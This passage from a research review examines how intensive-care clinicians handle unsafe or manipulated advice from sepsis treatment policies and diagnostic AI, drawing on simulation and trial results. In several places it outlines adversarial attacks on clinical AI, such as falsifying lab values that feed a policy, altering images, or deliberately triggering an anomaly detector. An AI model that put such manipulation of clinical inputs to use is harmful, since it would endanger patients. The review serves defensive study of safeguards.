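In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) studied the kind of advice an RL sepsis policy gives. Their team included Komorowski, who led development of the AI Clinician. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

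Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor chose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change the doses. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Four of the six recommendations were safe. The other two involved extreme doses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure.

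In Festor and colleagues' study, doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion without stopping the recommendation. Doctors did not stop about 13 unsafe recommendations, and in about six of those cases they did not ask for a senior opinion either.

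In a hospital, unsafe advice should be much rarer than the simulation's one recommendation in three. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 8 of the 10, along with 287 of the 990 safe ones. About 97% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Stopping safe advice does little harm if the doctor's own dose is equally good, but it removes much of the benefit of the system. Because most rejected recommendations would be safe, a hospital also could not treat a rejection as a sign of an attack.

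Rejecting advice does not remove its influence. Festor and colleagues measured influence as

(final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose),

which is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it completely. Suppose a doctor plans a vasopressor dose of 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18. The influence is 0.08/0.40 = 0.2. The doctor has rejected the recommendation but has nearly doubled the dose.

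Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in how much safe and unsafe advice influenced doctors. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 after unsafe recommendations and 0.01 after safe ones, largely because the unsafe recommendations were further from what doctors normally give. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a senior opinion, which would limit the harm if the senior doctor disagreed.

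In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse also tried up to three times to persuade the doctor to let the unsafe recommendation go ahead. Only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, agreed.

The 83% is probably too optimistic for a real attack. The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves and made the unsafe ones extreme enough that most clinicians would object. An attacker could choose a harmful dose within the normal range, which was wide in this experiment even among doctors with identical information. The doctors also had no time pressure. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure appeared to make automation bias more severe, though it did not make it more frequent.

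The doctors in these experiments also had accurate data. If someone falsifies a lactate result in the hospital record, the false value goes to both the policy and the doctor, so a dose that is wrong for the patient looks consistent with the record. None of the experiments tested how often a doctor would stop such a dose.

### Partial acceptance of a sepsis policy's advice

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, showed clinicians recommendations from a real RL policy, the AI Clinician, which they had retrained on 18,143 patients from MIMIC-IV. Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while each treated four patients on a screen, one without AI and three with it. The researchers chose moments when the policy disagreed with what doctors had usually done.

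Clinicians chose the policy's treatment 33% of the time without seeing the advice and about 42% of the time with it, a difference of about two of the 24 decisions in each condition. Agreement with the treatment preferred by a majority of senior doctors fell from 63% to 50%, but this change was not statistically significant. When clinicians with AI advice departed from the senior doctors' choice, they fully adopted the policy's choice in only 6 of 36 decisions.

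The recordings help explain this pattern. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, and two accepted some part of it every time. Three either accepted a recommendation completely or rejected it. Twelve did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. For example, they might accept the vasopressor but add fluid, change the dose, or wait two hours to see whether fluid alone worked.

Clinicians can filter out bad advice by modifying a recommendation, but this also produces treatments that nobody has evaluated. A policy's estimated value, or a certificate for it, applies only to the policy's own actions. If a doctor gives half the recommended fluid and delays the vasopressor, neither applies to the treatment the patient receives.

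A larger experiment suggests that doctors are fairly good at this filtering. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman and colleagues first tested a sepsis system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex decisions along with the system's advice.

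Physicians who received plain recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions. Always following the advice would have led to the best treatment in only 31.8%, so the physicians did not simply obey it. The researchers think the advice prompted them to reconsider their own assessment. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice, meant to leave more of the reasoning to them, chose the best treatment in only 42.9% of decisions. Whether the poor advice helped or harmed the physicians depends on how they would have done without it.

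The advice in this experiment was wrong because the cases were hard, and nobody had chosen the errors to cause harm. Physicians did far worse in Barrit and colleagues' experiment, where the errors were deliberate and the model could generate arguments for them. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to any one cause.

### Wrong diagnoses and withheld ones

Clinicians' mistakes after wrong diagnostic advice are easier to count, because most cases have an accepted answer. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, who may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these.

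In one trial, clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time without AI. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, a change about four times as large.

One possible remedy is to hide unreliable predictions. A hospital could use a detector like those for false glucose readings and suppress the advice whenever an input looks suspicious. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 clinicians using 45 real cases of respiratory failure. Some clinicians saw all the model's predictions. For the others, the software replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table shows treatment decisions for the conditions on which the model was likely to mislead clinicians.

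| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives (needed treatment not given) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives (unneeded treatment given) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions removed the extra false positives but none of the extra false negatives. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, or that the predictions still on the screen drew their attention away from it. The extra false negatives remained even though the clinicians had to confirm beforehand that they understood the message.

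A real detector would probably do worse than the software in this experiment, which withheld every wrong prediction because the researchers knew the right answers. Only about 11% of the predictions it withheld were correct. The detectors that Elnawawy and colleagues trained missed almost three in ten attacks on the patients who were easiest to attack. An attacker might also trigger the detector on purpose by making a reading look suspicious. If clinicians undertreat when advice is withheld, this could harm a patient without changing any recommendation.

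Experience with decision-support software may reduce the effect. Among clinicians who had never used such software at work, false negatives rose by 13 points when the software withheld predictions, compared with 2 points among those who had. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to separate the effects of these differences.

### Would an attack destroy trust?

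An attack can reduce clinicians' trust in a model only if they find out that its advice was wrong. In Barrit and colleagues' experiment, most of the physicians who made harmful decisions noticed nothing. An undetected attack is therefore more likely to lead clinicians to rely on wrong advice than to make them trust the model less.

When people notice errors, their trust can fall quickly. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* measured pharmacists' trust case by case as they used software that identifies pills. A wrong identification lowered trust by an average of 15.8 points, and a correct one raised it by 3.0. At those rates, it takes five or six correct identifications to make up for one error.

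This is only a rough guide to how long a loss of trust lasts. The changes varied widely in size between cases, and gains just after an error may differ from the average. Changes in trust also shrank by about 0.4 points with each further error, so a long run of errors would do less damage than the first few would lead one to expect. A pharmacist who sees dozens of pills in an hour could recover trust the same morning, while a doctor who uses a sepsis policy a few times a week might take much longer, or might stop using it and never see the correct answers that could rebuild trust.

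Other studies also found that errors reduce trust, but they add little about its recovery. According to the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, some studies found that trust collapsed after errors even when the system performed as well as expected. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, whose participants were mostly nurses, people who trusted the AI more in one case also tended to trust it more in the next. Earlier advice may have had a lasting effect, or some people may give higher ratings throughout.

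Nobody appears to have measured clinicians' trust before and after an adversarial attack on a medical RL system. An attack could affect trust differently from an ordinary error. A doctor who learns that someone falsified a blood result might blame the hospital's network and continue to trust the policy, but might also start to doubt every number on the screen. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians discussed AI advice for a patient with sepsis, and their openness to it in complex decisions often depended on whether they trusted the underlying data.

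It is also unclear whether disclosing the cause would help. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* calls for studies that compare acknowledging an error, explaining it and correcting it. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* cites two studies in which patients thought a human could learn from a mistake but an AI could not, which made trust harder to repair. A hospital might answer that objection by showing that it had closed the route the attacker used. However, these studies concerned patients, and clinicians may react differently.

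Such an experiment should measure reliance as well as trust. After a wrong recommendation, researchers could tell one group of doctors that an attacker had altered the data, tell another that the policy had made a mistake, and give a third no reason. All three groups would then receive a mix of good and bad advice. Disclosing the cause would be useful if it helped doctors reject more of the bad advice without rejecting more of the good. Higher trust alone would not be a success, because doctors should rely less on the system while an attack continues.

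### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Explanations are the most studied safeguard, and the results are mostly disappointing. In the 2023 trial of biased diagnoses, clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw only the model's prediction and by 9.1 when they also saw an explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, doctors prescribed with no advice, with other doctors' doses, with the AI Clinician's dose, or with that dose and a list of the measurements behind it. The AI's dose shifted fluid prescriptions by 90 ml an hour on its own and by 85 with the explanation. Doctors' opinions of the explanations did not predict whether they followed the advice.

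In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 of the doctors in the simulated ward looked. Unsafe recommendations drew about 37% more glances to the AI's screen than safe ones, almost all of them to the recommendation itself. The doctors did not clearly look more at the explanations, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference. They also did not look significantly more often at the patient's chart or monitor, where they could have found information that contradicted the recommendation.

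An explanation might make false advice more convincing when an attacker has altered the policy's inputs. If an attacker lowers the recorded blood pressure and the policy recommends a vasopressor as a result, a truthful explanation would cite low blood pressure, which a doctor would find sensible. The explanation might still help if it leads the doctor to measure the blood pressure again.

There is much less evidence on uncertainty displays. One screen in Sivaraman and colleagues' 2023 study was similar to one, as it ranked five treatments by estimated value and showed how often doctors had chosen each. Clinicians agreed with the policy about as often with this screen as with a plain recommendation. A confidence figure would also be calculated from the same false input as the advice. For instance, the altered photograph of a harmless mole led to a wrong diagnosis with 100% confidence.

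Some evidence supports having clinicians form their own judgment before they see an AI's advice. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred to an AI noticeably more often when they saw its suggestion first. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis both as a first and as a second opinion, so the order may matter less when the advice is good. Judging first also does not fully protect clinicians from bad advice. In a simulation by Festor and colleagues, every doctor chose a dose before seeing the AI's, and the unsafe recommendations still influenced them.

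General training and warnings do not fully protect clinicians from wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose chatbot gave answers with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose chatbot gave correct answers. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial does not show whether the course reduced the harm. The doctors in the simulated ward knew that the AI had not yet been tested prospectively, but they still let 17% of its unsafe recommendations through.

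A second opinion is more promising, particularly for junior doctors. In the simulation, juniors asked for one in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors, and unsafe advice led to more requests than safe advice. The combined rate of 92% assumes that a senior doctor would always reject the unsafe dose. If seniors reject 83% of such doses, the rate is nearer 90%. It could be lower still if both doctors work from the same falsified record.

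The best check on falsified data is probably new data from a source the attacker can't reach. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the 2023 sepsis study said unprompted that they would want to examine the patient further, for example by raising the patient's legs to test the response to extra fluid or using bedside ultrasound. Some considered this more reliable than any information the AI had. These checks take time, so a hospital might require them only before a large or unusual dose, but an attacker could still aim for a dose that looks ordinary.

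Researchers could test these safeguards against an attack by changing one part of Festor and colleagues' simulation. They would falsify a blood result, let an actual RL policy calculate the dose, and show half the doctors the true chart and half the falsified one. The mannequin would still show the patient's real condition, and the doctors could order a repeat test. The difference between the two groups would show how much doctors rely on accurate data of their own to stop unsafe doses. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* quotes the engineer Dane Morey as arguing that people and AI together have to be able to cope when the algorithm performs poorly.
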